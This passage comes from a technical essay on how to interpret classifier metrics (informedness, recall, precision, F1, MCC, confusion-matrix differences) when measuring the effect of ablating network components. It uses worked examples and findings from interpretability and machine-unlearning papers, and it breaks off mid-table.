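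Informedness, also called Youden's J, is recall plus specificity minus 1, which is the same as recall minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that ignores the image, whether it never uses the target's label, always uses it or uses it at random. It is also twice the balanced accuracy minus 1:

| | Baseline | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.9 | 59.7 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 88.9 | 50.0 |
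| Informedness | 77.8 | 19.4 | 71.1 | 83.7 | 77.8 | 0.0 |

The new scale is easier to read because a lost class scores 0 instead of 50 and a loss of recall is no longer halved. Informedness for ski resorts falls from 62.8 to 28.0 with four units removed and to 7.0 with twenty. These figures match the approximate recalls given earlier because informedness equals recall when there are no false positives. Proportions are also meaningful on this scale. The 20 surviving units keep 88 percent of the intact network's informedness, which is hard to see from the fall in balanced accuracy from 81.4 to 77.7.

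But rescaling a number adds no information. Any pair of changes that leaves balanced accuracy the same also leaves informedness the same, so case D stays exactly at the baseline. The ski-resort score with 492 units removed becomes 55.4 after rescaling, which could come from a recall of 55.4 percent with no false positives or a recall of 100 percent with a false positive rate of 44.6 percent.

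## Recall of the target class

Recall is the usual score for a component's effect on one class because it uses only images of that class. The number of those images is fixed, so an ablation can change recall only by changing how many of them the model classifies correctly. Recall correctly stays at 80.0 in case B, which lowers both one-vs-rest accuracy and balanced accuracy.

Recall also doesn't depend on how common the class is in the test set. For this reason, *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, treats recall and specificity as properties of the classifier. Opitz proves that macro recall, the average of the recalls of all classes, is also unaffected by how common each class is in the test set. How common the class was in the training data can still affect recall, because it influences what the network learned.

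### How rivals change the score

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, use the margin to measure how correct a network is on a single image. Recall is the share of target images with a positive margin, and an ablation changes each margin as follows:

change in margin = change in the target's logit − change in the highest rival logit

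Only the first term concerns the target's own evidence. In case C, that term is zero on every image, but recall still rises from 80 to 92 percent because the neighbor's logit falls, which raises 12 margins above zero.

Such a gain in recall can depend on a class that the component does not affect. Suppose the logits on some image are 7.0 for the target, 7.4 for the neighbor and 7.2 for a third class. If ablating the component lowers the neighbor's logit by 1, the third class has the highest logit and the image is still misclassified. If the third class's logit were 6.0, the same ablation would correct the label.

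Ablating a component can even raise recall when the component supplied evidence for the target. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a filter with a selectivity of 0.92 for "dog" and 0.31 for "cat". When the researchers amplified filters associated with "cat" to make a network label a dog photograph as a cat, the probability of "dog" sometimes went up. Restricting the edit to filters that respond most strongly to the requested class raised the success rate from 58.9 to 76.3 percent. Ablating a filter that responds to both classes, but more strongly to "dog", would probably lower the "dog" logit more than the "cat" logit, so the network would correctly label some cat photographs that it had labeled "dog".

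Other components may help the target class only by lowering the logits of competing classes. Poonia and Jain (2025) accounted for this possibility in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, which studies how an assigned persona changes a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions. They measured the correct option's logit relative to the mean logit of all four options, since a component might support the correct answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones. Ablating such a component in a classifier would reduce recall without changing the target's logit. The component contributes in the sense that it helps the network classify target images correctly, but it supplies no evidence for the target.

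*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to experiments that replace a component's activity, recommends checking the logits of individual answers because indiscriminate damage can look like an improvement when the network starts out favoring a wrong answer. Damage tends to flatten the scores, which lowers the leading answer's score the most. This can happen with any target image that the intact network misclassifies.

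Output bias also changes recall, raising it to 98 percent in case D and lowering it to zero in case E. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a result close to case E in a real network. In *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, they studied models that classify speakers as cognitively healthy or impaired from their spoken descriptions of a picture. In one model, Kimi-Audio, they zeroed 0.5 percent of the neurons in one type of layer. This changed the model's answer for 88 percent of the healthy speakers it had classified correctly, compared with an average of 16 percent when they zeroed random sets of the same number of neurons. Most of this effect was output bias, since one constant shift toward "impaired" accounted for 91 percent of the mean squared change in the model's log-odds.

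### Classes that improve after an ablation

Researchers noticed early on that damaging a network can improve its recall for some classes. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small network with two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to read handwritten digits. It classified 94.6 percent of 10,000 test images correctly. They removed each of the 20 first-layer units in turn and measured the recall of each digit.

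| Unit removed | Change in overall accuracy (points) | Changes by digit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 lose over 80 points each; 6 and 8 lose around 30 |
| 19 | −11.6 | 1 loses far more than any other digit |
| 3 | −25.4 | 5 gains 5.7 percent |
| 6 | −1.4 | little effect |

Meyes and colleagues describe no random-neuron control, but they removed each unit in the layer in turn, which gives a good basis for comparison. Removing unit 11, 13 or 18 had as little effect as removing unit 6, so losing a unit does not by itself disrupt the network. The gain for the digit 5 is the largest from any of the 20 removals, so it is not typical.

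They suggest that training gets a few digits wrong in order to get many more right, and that removing unit 3 undid one such tradeoff. Recall of fives can't confirm this, because it doesn't count other digits mislabeled as "5". The test set contains 892 fives, so the gain is about 50 images, while the other nine digits lost about 2,600 correct answers. If a fifth of those 2,600 images were now labeled "5", the network would have over 500 new false fives, and the gain of 50 would look like a bias toward the label, as in case D. If almost none were, unit 3 had more likely been supporting a rival of the digit 5, as in case C.

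The gains also occurred in VGG-19, a much larger network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Meyes and colleagues removed groups of similar filters that made up 10 or 25 percent of a layer, then measured each class's top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the five highest-scoring ones. Accuracy fell for most classes but rose for some.

*What Do Neurons Listen To?* added a random control. It studied an audio network with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, trained on unlabeled recordings, and a linear classifier that assigns genres from the network's features. Among the neurons that were active for only a few genres and often active for a given one, "classical" and "jazz" shared 26. Zeroing these 26, out of nearly 37,000, improved results for "country" and "pop", while zeroing 26 random neurons had no effect on any genre.

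The control makes it unlikely that removing just any 26 neurons would have produced the gains. It is a weaker check on whether the genre matters, because the method selects neurons that are often active, and random ones may be mostly inactive. To address this, Zhao and colleagues also drew random sets that matched their selected neurons in activity. Six of their eight strongest sets still had a significantly larger effect than the matched random sets.

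The number of random draws also matters. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared neuron sets for 16 constructs with random sets of equal size and found that a few random sets did far more damage than the rest because they happened to include neurons the network depends on. At the end of training, only 8 of the 16 selected sets did more damage than every one of 320 random sets. A single random draw would usually miss the most damaging random sets and make the selected neurons look more special than they are.

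We can only conclude from the recall of "country" that the intact network misclassified some country clips that it classified correctly without the 26 neurons. To confirm that removing the neurons weakened a competing label, we would have to check whether the "country" logit rose on those clips or the logit of their former label fell.

### Floor and ceiling effects

The intact audio network classified "classical" and "jazz" with 100 percent accuracy, and the paper mentions no drop for either genre after the ablation. The 26 neurons may still contribute to both, because a class at 100 percent recall can lose a lot of evidence before its smallest margin reaches zero and a label flips.

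How far recall falls for a given loss depends on how many margins are near zero to begin with. Suppose the margins of a class's images follow a normal distribution and an ablation lowers every one of them by one standard deviation:

| Recall before (%) | Recall after (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 | 98.2 | 1.7 |
| 95.0 | 74.0 | 21.0 |
| 80.0 | 43.7 | 36.3 |
| 50.0 | 15.9 | 34.1 |
| 5.0 | 0.4 | 4.6 |

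The loss of evidence is the same in every row, but the drop in recall varies by a factor of 20. So a component that supports all classes equally would appear to specialize in the classes of medium difficulty.

Research on pruning, which shrinks a network by removing many of its weights, suggests that starting levels matter in practice. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that removing 90 percent of the weights caused statistically significant relative changes in recall for 637 classes. *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm* (Good, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that heavy pruning makes recall relatively worse for classes that were already below the network's overall accuracy and relatively better for classes above it. An equal loss of margin in every class could produce this pattern, as in the table, where the gap between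 the classes that start at 95 and 80 percent grows from 15 to 30 points. An equal loss would not explain why the 2022 paper found the opposite pattern with light pruning.

Thresholds also distort the comparison between components. Suppose a target image has a margin of 3.0 and three components each supply 1.1 of it. The label changes only when all three are removed. If each is ablated separately, none seems to matter, but if they are ablated cumulatively, the whole effect is attributed to the last one removed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* therefore advises against accuracy for exploratory work, where researchers are still looking for the components that matter, but considers it suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis.

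Real networks have this kind of redundancy. Meyes and colleagues found that the digit network still recognized more than half of all sixes when either unit 12 or unit 19 was missing, but not when both were.

When an attention head is removed from a language model, other heads sometimes compensate. The patching guide cites a study in which they made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. Unchanged recall after removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the component contributes nothing, especially for a class whose recall is near 100 percent.

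At the other end of the scale, recall can't fall below zero, so once it gets there it can't show whether further unlearning has any effect, even if evidence of the class remains. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested models that had unlearned one class of CIFAR-10. Four methods reduced forget accuracy to between 0.00 and 0.02 percent, but a linear probe trained on the models' internal features still identified 70 to 83 percent of that class's images. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* tracked the unlearning of the class "airplane". Forget accuracy dropped to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while probe accuracy hardly changed throughout. A high probe score does not prove that a trace of the class remains, because a probe on a model that never saw the class also gets a substantial score.

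### Rank deficit

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, used a finer score than recall, called rank deficit. They ranked all the classes by the network's output for each image, then ablated a group of units and counted how many places the correct class fell. A class's rank deficit is the average fall across its images. A fall from 2nd place to 200th changes the rank deficit but not recall.

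Researchers tested AlexNet on 50 ImageNet classes and three other networks on eight classes. In each layer, they sorted the units into 16 equal groups by their selectivity for the class and their overall activity. Ablating the most selective and most active group usually caused by far the largest deficit in identifying the class. A linear probe could also identify the class from units that were much more active for other classes, but ablating those units did not affect the network's ability to identify it.

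The largest deficits differed a lot between classes. Ablating one group in the third convolutional layer pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, while "junco", a bird, never fell by more than 60. The bookcase units didn't necessarily supply five times as much evidence, because a small drop in a logit can lower a class by hundreds of places when many logits lie close together. A few images can also dominate the average. With 50 images per class, an average deficit of 60 places totals 3,000, which four images could account for.

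The rank deficit can keep increasing after recall reaches zero. Like recall, however, it does not reflect a shrinking margin while the correct class stays in first place, because the deficit remains zero.

It also depends on the other classes' logits, because an image's rank is one plus the number of classes with a higher logit than the correct class. Lowering the logit of a single neighboring class can move the target up by only one place per image, so an ablation like case C would barely affect the score in a network with 1,000 classes. Output bias affects the score much more, because subtracting a large enough constant from the target's logit puts the target last on every image.

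### Making a network forget chain-link fences

Shah and colleagues reported recall for both the target class and the other classes. Their method, COAR, estimates how much each component adds to the margin on a given image. It zeroes many random subsets of components, records the margin each time and fits a linear regression to the results. They applied it to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, treating each of its 22,720 convolutional filters as a component.

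To make the network forget "chain-link fence", they looked for filters with a much larger estimated effect on 10 fence images than on 50 random images. Ablating the top eight lowered accuracy on fences from 66 to 20 percent. Overall accuracy was preserved, but a drop in one of 1,000 classes would hardly change it. Comparing individual classes gives much better evidence, and this comparison showed no impact on any other class. For "folding chair", "military uniform" and "revolver", they ablated 15 filters each and again found a large drop for the target, but compared it only with average accuracy.

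The class-by-class comparison rules out broad damage to the network but not output bias. If the eight filters had only added a constant to the fence logit on every image, ablating them would have lowered the recall of fences and left the other recalls unchanged or slightly higher. COAR's search could have selected such filters, because its criterion is a drop in the margins of fence images with little change elsewhere. Changing the fence logit would have little effect on other margins, since "chain-link fence" is rarely the strongest rival on a random photograph. Measuring the fence logit on images without fences would help to settle the question.

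### When a fall in recall supports a claim

A fall in recall shows that the network gave fewer target images the right label after the ablation. It supports the stronger claim that the component supplied evidence for the target under these conditions:

- The target's own logit falls on the images that change label. Otherwise the ablation may have strengthened a rival.
- The logit falls more on target images than on other images. Case A meets this condition, but case E does not, because its logit falls equally everywhere.
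- The fall is larger than for many random sets of components with the same size, layers and typical activity.
- Other classes that started at a similar recall do not fall as much. A class that started near 100 percent is a poor comparison, because it could lose the same amount of evidence with hardly any change in its score.

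## Precision and the scores built on it

Recall is computed only on images of the target class, so it doesn't reflect false alarms. Precision does, because it measures how often the network is right when it predicts the target class. A component can matter a great deal to the target class without affecting precision.

Let *q* be the share of test images that show the target, and keep *R* for recall and *F* for the false positive rate. Then

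precision = qR / (qR + (1 − q)F)

At the baseline, *q* is 0.1, *R* is 0.8 and *F* is 20/900, so precision is 80 percent. Precision depends on *R* and *F* only through their ratio *R*/*F*, so it does not change when both shrink by the same factor. In case A, true positives fall from 80 to 20 and false positives from 20 to 5. The network loses three quarters of its correct target labels, but precision stays at 80 percent, so it fails the movement test.

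The exact tie in case A comes from the invented counts. In a real network, precision would probably rise after such an ablation, because false positives tend to have smaller margins than true positives, so a general fall in the target's logit removes them first. The component would then look harmful to the class it supports.

Precision also fails the stillness test, because the neighbor's 60 extra false positives in case B lower it to 50 percent.

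Precision is also recall divided by *m*, the number of images given the target's label divided by the number that show the target. In case A, *m* falls from 1 to 0.25 along with recall. In case B, *m* rises to 1.6, so a recall of 80% gives a precision of 50%. Precision therefore combines two of the meanings of "contribution", correct classification of target images and use of the label, and changes in one can cancel changes in the other.

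### When the label disappears

Precision is undefined in case E, where the network never uses the target's label. This matters most when researchers average precision over all classes, because one undefined class makes the whole average undefined, as Brzezinski and colleagues point out. Software avoids this by filling in a value or skipping the class. The widely used Python library scikit-learn fills in 0 by default and gives a warning, according to its documentation page *sklearn.metrics.precision recall fscore support*. Users can choose 1 instead, or choose "not a number" to drop the class from the average.

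Suppose all ten classes start with a precision of 80 percent. After the ablation in case E, the 100 images that previously got the target's label are spread evenly over the other nine labels, and 10 of them now get the correct label. The precision of each of those nine labels falls to 73.0 percent.

| Convention for the lost class | Average precision over classes |
|---|---|
| Score 0 | 65.7 |
| Score 1 | 75.7 |
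| Skip the class | 73.0 |

The same predictions lower the average precision across classes by 14.3, 4.3 or 7.0 points, depending on whether the lost class's undefined precision is scored as 0, scored as 1 or skipped. Scoring it as 1 treats the class that the network lost as its best class. Skipping it is less misleading, but the average then covers ten classes before the ablation and nine after. Precision also doesn't approach a natural value as the network assigns the label to fewer images. When only one image still gets the label, precision is 100 percent if that image belongs to the target class and 0 if it doesn't.

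### One ablation, several test sets

Adding test images of the other classes in the same proportions leaves *F* unchanged but increases the number of false positives. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) held recall at 80 percent and specificity at 90 percent and changed only the share of positive cases. Precision fell from 88.9 percent when half the cases were positive to 0.8 percent when one in a thousand was.

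The same thing happens to the measured effect of an ablation. Here are the worked network and two of its ablations, with 100 target images in each test set:

| Share of target images | Images of other classes | Baseline precision | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 90.0 |
| 10% | 900 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| 1% | 9,900 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 8.3 |

In case B, precision falls by 7.3, 30.0 or 18.3 points depending on the test set, although the network and the ablation are the same in every row. The drop doesn't grow steadily as the target gets rarer, because at 1 percent prevalence precision is already much lower before the ablation.

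Converting precision to odds removes this problem:

precision / (1 − precision) = (q / (1 − q)) × (R/F)

In case B, *R*/*F* falls from 36 to 9, so the odds fall by a factor of four on all three test sets. *R*/*F* is the positive likelihood ratio, which Baygin and colleagues list among the metrics that don't depend on class frequency. It is a better metric to report when comparing a change in precision across data sets, although it still doesn't change in case A.

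All of this assumes that the extra images resemble the old ones. If the 9,000 extra images came from classes that look nothing like the target, false positives would stay near 20 and precision near 80 percent. Baygin and colleagues caution that score distributions in real data rarely stay the same when the class mix changes.

### F1

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, combines recall and label use in a different way:

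F1 = 2R / (1 + m)

Precision stays the same when recall and *m* fall by the same factor, because the two changes cancel. F1 adds 1 to *m* in its denominator, which weakens this effect, so F1 drops from 80.0 to 32.0 in case A and passes the movement test there. But it also falls to 61.5 in case B and to 68.9 in case C, where recall rises. In case D, pure output bias lowers it to 51.6.

F1 can still remain unchanged when recall falls. If the model stops assigning the target's label to 10 target images and 15 images of other classes, recall falls to 70 percent but F1 stays at 80.0.

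Class frequency also affects F1 and can reverse a ranking of components. On the test set with 10 percent target images, F1 falls by 48.0 points in case A and 18.5 in case B. With 1 percent target images, F1 falls from a baseline of 40.0 by 17.1 points in case A and 24.9 in case B. The component in case B, which supplies only the neighbor's evidence, now looks more important to the target than the component in case A, which supplies the target's own.

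When recall is zero, the value of F1 depends on how it is defined. Brzezinski and colleagues treat F1 as undefined whenever the network misses every target image, because recall is then zero and precision is either zero or undefined. The formula from counts, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), gives 0 instead. It is undefined only if TP, FP and FN are all zero, for example when a test set has no images of the target and the network never uses the target's label.

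When class unlearning succeeds, the forgotten class is absent from both the data and the predictions on a test set of retained classes. Baygin and colleagues give an example with three labels, one of them absent in this way. The average F1 is 0.667 if the software infers the list of labels from the data and 0.444 if the user supplies all three. In the second setting, a model that correctly never predicts the forgotten label loses a third of its score.

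### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables: whether an image shows the target and whether it gets the target's label. It runs from −1 to 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

On a fixed test set it helps to write it as informedness (*R* − *F*) multiplied by a factor for label use. If *u* is the share of all images that get the target's label,

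MCC = (R − F) × √(q(1 − q) / (u(1 − u)))

| | Baseline | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informedness (%) | 77.8 | 19.4 | 71.1 | 83.7 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Label-use factor | 1.00 | 1.92 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 | undefined |
| MCC × 100 | 77.8 | 37.4 | 58.2 | 67.3 | 52.0 | undefined |

In case D, informedness doesn't change, and the whole fall in MCC comes from the network using the label 2.8 times as often. Case A is distorted in the other direction. Informedness falls to a quarter of its baseline value, but the label has become rare, which nearly doubles the factor, so MCC falls only by about half. In case C, informedness rises and MCC falls, even though the ablation didn't change the target's logit.

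MCC is undefined in case E because no image gets the target's label, although scikit-learn returns 0. That value is less arbitrary for MCC than for precision, since an MCC of 0 indicates chance performance and a network that ignores the image does no better than chance.

### The case for one summary number

F1 and MCC are popular for good reasons. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, a 2026 guide, presents the usual argument that F1 is valuable on imbalanced data because it is low whenever either precision or recall is low, so a network can't get a high F1 by sacrificing one for the other.

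Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, consider F1 scores too high on imbalanced data and prefer MCC, which is high only if the classifier does well in all four categories of the confusion matrix. In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023), they propose MCC as the standard metric for binary classification.

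Unlike MCC, F1 leaves out true negatives. In an example from Baygin and colleagues with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, F1 is 0.90 whether there are no true negatives or 10,000, while MCC rises from −0.10 to 0.90. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), which is about choosing language models as judges, considers this omission a serious fault because a judge can do badly on negative cases and still have a high F1. Hand and colleagues accept it where true negatives don't matter, as in a document search, where correctly ignoring a large number of documents shouldn't raise the score. They also observe that F1, unlike precision or recall, is not the probability of any event.

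This debate is about choosing a classifier, and there is a strong case for using MCC for that, because a high MCC rules out several kinds of failure at once. But an ablation study interprets a *fall* in the score, which could mean that the network recognizes fewer target images, that it now gives the target's label to a neighbor's images, or that it uses the label more often in general. If a score responds to more kinds of error, an ablation study that uses it will attribute more kinds of error to the component.

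A summary score is also hardly needed here, because on a fixed test set F1 and MCC add no information beyond recall and the number of false positives.

### When the behavior is a false alarm

Precision is more useful when researchers suspect that a component causes false alarms. Baygin and colleagues recommend precision, measured at the class frequency expected in use, as the primary metric when false alarms have serious consequences. It also helps researchers avoid mistaking any drop in false alarms for an improvement, because it rises only if false alarms fall by a larger proportion than correct labels. In case A, false alarms fall by three quarters, but the network's remaining target labels are no more reliable than before.

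A rise in precision can still be due to a change in output bias. In the reverse of case D, a network starts with 98 true and 182 false positives, and an ablation removes the constant that favored the target. Precision rises from 35 to 80 percent, but the ranking of the images stays the same. The component caused the false positives by making the network use the label too freely, and changing the threshold would have corrected this equally well.

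*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (Zhou, 2026) includes this comparison in an ablation study. Zhou used 355 pairs of construction scenes, with the same worker pasted near an excavator in one image and far from it in the other, and asked two visual question-answering models whether the worker was in danger of being struck. Qwen2.5-VL answered yes for 300 of the near images and 263 of the far ones. InternVL3.5 answered yes for all 710 images.

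From these counts, precision is 53.3 percent for Qwen and 50.0 percent for InternVL, but their false positive rates differ much more, at 74 and 100 percent. When half the images in a test set are dangerous, precision can't fall much below 50 percent unless the model does worse than guessing. Even a discussion of false alarms should therefore report the false positive rate alongside precision.

Zhou searched Qwen for attention heads and neurons that produced the false alarms. A group counted as a cause only if removing it raised specificity by at least 5 points and lowered recall by no more than 2. The effect also had to exceed that of 95 percent of random groups and recur in at least four of five splits of the data. Zhou then compared each intervention with a simple shift of the decision threshold at the same recall. Removing heads or neurons did not eliminate the bias. Correcting the decision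 with the model's internal information about the worker's position did better than a threshold shift, raising specificity from 36 to 58 percent at matched recall.

An ordinary test set may contain too few relevant images for precision to detect such a component. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, split each ImageNet class's logit into a sum of components and looked for those that respond to something other than the object. One component of "hummingbird" responds to bird feeders. The network labels a feeder "hummingbird" even when no bird is present, but the standard test set can't reveal this if it has no pictures of feeders without birds. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore collected 75 images for each of 100 such features, showing the feature without the object.

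Removing the positive contribution of these components from the logits raised the mean AUROC for separating real members of a class from the misleading images from 0.630 to 0.763, and lowered test accuracy from 57.4 to 56.8 percent. Output bias can't explain the AUROC gain, because the ranking used each class's predicted probability, and adding a constant to that class's logit would leave the order unchanged. The starting AUROC of 0.630 is probably too low, because an image entered the collection only if at least two of four networks, including this one, had already mislabeled it.

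A class's false positives can also help explain why another class lost accuracy. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, studied training on random crops of images, which raises average accuracy on ImageNet but lowers it for some classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels "car", and recall of "wheel" falls. They counted each class's false positives at different crop strengths and adjusted the cropping for the 50 classes whose false positives had grown most. Accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes rose from 53.9 to 56.3 percent. An earlier approach instead removed the cropping from the classes that had lost accuracy, which lowered their accuracy to 43.0 percent in the same comparison.

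These experiments changed the training rather than a component, but the same count of false positives would help with the audio network in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*. If the classical and jazz neurons had been causing the network to mislabel country and pop clips as "classical" or "jazz", ablating them should reduce the false positives for those labels. Some false positives aren't mistakes, however. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and Kirichenko and colleagues found that 87 percent of the relevant images could carry either label. An ablation that moves images between those two classes changes the precision of both without making the network worse at recognizing what the images show.

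## Confusion-matrix entries

A fall in recall doesn't record which labels the lost images got, and a count of false positives doesn't record which classes the mislabeled images came from. The full confusion matrix contains both. To see what an ablation changed, subtract the intact network's matrix from the ablated network's, entry by entry:

difference in row *i*, column *j* = count after − count before

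An image that loses one label gains another in the same row, so every row of this difference matrix adds up to zero. The matrix has three regions:

- The target's row holds the change in true positives on the diagonal. Its other entries give the labels that gained or lost the target's images.
- The rest of the target's column gives the classes whose images gained or lost the target's label. These entries add up to the change in false positives.
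- The remaining block holds changes that don't involve the target, such as a wolf relabeled "fox", which the four one-vs-rest counts miss.

### Cases A, B and C as difference matrices

Merging the eight classes that are neither the target nor its neighbor gives a matrix small enough to read at a glance. The worked example leaves some of the destinations open, so this table fills in plausible ones:

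| Case | Images of | Target's label | Neighbor's label | Other eight labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: evidence for the target removed | target | −60 | +45 | +15 |
| | neighbor | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| | other eight | −5 | +1 | +4 |
| B: evidence for a neighbor removed | target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | neighbor | +60 | −60 | 0 |
| | other eight | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: neighbor's score lowered everywhere | target | +12 | −12 | 0 |
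| | neighbor | +50 | −60 | +10 |
| | other eight | +5 | −15 | +10 |

One-vs-rest accuracy is nearly the same in cases A and C (91.5 and 91.7 percent), but the target's row changes in opposite directions. Precision is similar in B and C (50.0 and 55.1 percent), but in B only the neighbor's own images stop receiving the neighbor's label, while in C images of every class do, as we would expect if that label's score had dropped on every image. Overall accuracy can fall by the same amount in A and B, but the lost correct answers are in different rows.

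An output bias toward the target, as in case D, also adds images to the target's column in every row. It shrinks the columns of all the other labels, which distinguishes it from case C, where only the neighbor's column shrinks.

A mild bias *against* the target is harder to recognize because it removes images from the target's column in every row, as case A does. A difference matrix therefore can't distinguish a loss of evidence from a shift in bias.

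The entries are also net changes. A zero in the target's row could mean no image moved, or 20 images left a label and 20 others replaced them. A table of old labels against new labels, made from the target's images alone, would show which happened.

### The size of the matrix

The confusion matrix for a network with *K* classes has *K*² entries, of which *K*(*K* − 1) can vary independently because each row adds up to a fixed total. Bau's team used 365 kinds of scene, which gives 133,225 entries for 36,500 validation images. ImageNet gives a million entries for 50,000 validation images, so at least 95 percent of the entries are zero. Many of the rest contain one or two images, which is too few to interpret individually.

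Merging a class with a neighboring one makes the counts larger, but someone has to choose the neighbor. The intact network's confusion matrix is a good basis for this choice because it doesn't depend on what the ablation did. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) analyzes the confusion matrix more systematically, as a network of classes.

### Errors between two chosen classes

If researchers know in advance which two classes matter, they can count only the errors between them. *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a test of unlearning methods based on this idea, called the interclass confusion test. The researchers took equal numbers of training images from two classes, such as cats and dogs, and swapped their labels. They trained a network on the altered training set, used an unlearning method to remove the influence of the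 swapped images, and measured how much of the confusion remained. Errors on the swapped images indicate memorization, while errors on new images of the same two classes indicate that the confusion has generalized.

*Targeted error* for a pair of classes is the share of their images that get the other class's label. Ordinary error counts every wrong label. A network that guesses at random among ten classes has an ordinary error of 90 percent but a targeted error of 10 percent.

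A low targeted error can therefore mean that the network is badly damaged. Goel and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment in which methods had to remove one whole class from a five-class network. Targeted error there is the removed class's recall, the share of its images that still get its label. Two existing methods, Amnesiac and LCODEC, lowered it on test images from 97.3 percent to 21.6 and 20.2 percent, close to the 20 percent that random guessing gives. The two networks' overall test errors were 74.3 and 80.3 percent, also close to the 80 percent that guessing gives, so the methods had ruined the network for every class.

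The interclass confusion test also detected traces of the removed data that the class-removal test missed. The researchers retrained only the last few layers of a 110-layer network from scratch and left the earlier layers unchanged. For class removal, retraining just the final layer was enough to match a fully retrained network on every measure of memorization. It was not enough in the interclass confusion test, where the confusion shrank gradually as they retrained more layers. This is probably because a network can pass the class-removal test by no longer using one label, but after a label swap it still has to use both labels correctly.

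Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, turned the idea into two nested scores. For swapped classes A and B,

IC-ERR = (all errors on images of A and B) / (number of images of A and B)

FGT-ERR = (images of A labeled B) + (images of B labeled A)

IC-ERR uses every off-diagonal entry in two rows of the matrix, while FGT-ERR uses only two entries. The paper gives IC-ERR as a rate and FGT-ERR as a count, which makes them awkward to compare. With 100 test images per class, both convert to numbers of images out of 200. The table does this for a ResNet trained on five classes of CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

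| Model | All errors on the two classes | Errors between the two | Errors with other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 112 | 92 | 20 |
| Retrained without the swapped images | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| EU-k (last block retrained) | 94 | 63 | 31 |
| Bad-T (imitates a deliberately bad model) | 95 | 27 | 68 |
| SCRUB (the paper's own method) | 38 | 20 | 18 |

EU-k and Bad-T fail in different ways, although they look equally bad by total errors. EU-k leaves most of the original confusion in place, and its other errors match those of the retrained model. Bad-T removes most of the confusion but more than triples the errors with other labels. Neither score is enough alone, because IC-ERR doesn't distinguish the two failures and FGT-ERR would make Bad-T look almost as good as SCRUB. Researchers still use the interclass confusion test, for example on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in *Mitigating Privacy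 Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026).

### Where lost images go

If an ablation lowers the target's logit and leaves the others unchanged, each image that loses the target's label must get the label of the class with the second-highest logit in the intact network. If any of these images gets a different label, the ablation must have changed at least one other logit. This check requires only the intact network's logits and the ablated network's labels.

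When a network stops recognizing a class, it often assigns that class's images to another class it considers likely. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, removed "cat" from a network trained on CIFAR-10. The network then labeled most cat images "dog", the class it had confused with cats the most before the removal. Roy, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *NOVO*, also state that images of a forgotten class get high scores for the next most probable classes.

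However, a sensible destination is not evidence that the network has forgotten the class. Kodge and colleagues warn that a large negative bias, as in case E, can pass accuracy-based tests of unlearning. This bias would send every cat image to its runner-up class, which is often "dog", so the destinations would look sensible too.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 without automobiles and then showed them automobile images. The networks labeled most of these "truck", more consistently than the original network's runner-up scores would predict. When the researchers left out a different class, the networks also assigned its images mainly to a few similar classes.

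### The nearest-class test

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turned this pattern into a test of whether an unlearned model treats the forgotten class as a retrained model would. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Train a few models from scratch without the forgotten class.
2. For each remaining class, such as "truck", fit a small classifier that sees only the truck logit and has to separate truck images from images of the other remaining classes.
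3. Run this classifier on images of the forgotten class and record the share it accepts as trucks.
4. Take the class with the highest average share as the nearest class. For automobiles, this is "truck".
5. Fit a new truck classifier on the unlearned model's logits, record the share of automobile images it accepts, and compare this with the share for the retrained models.

The table gives the accepted share, in percent, for one forgotten class from each of three datasets. Fine-tuning means further training on the remaining classes only. SalUn is an existing method that edits selected weights, and TREW is the method the paper proposes.

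| Forgotten class → nearest class | Retrained | Fine-tuning | SalUn | TREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 → 3 (MNIST) | 74.6 | 58.7 | 7.4 | 71.3 |
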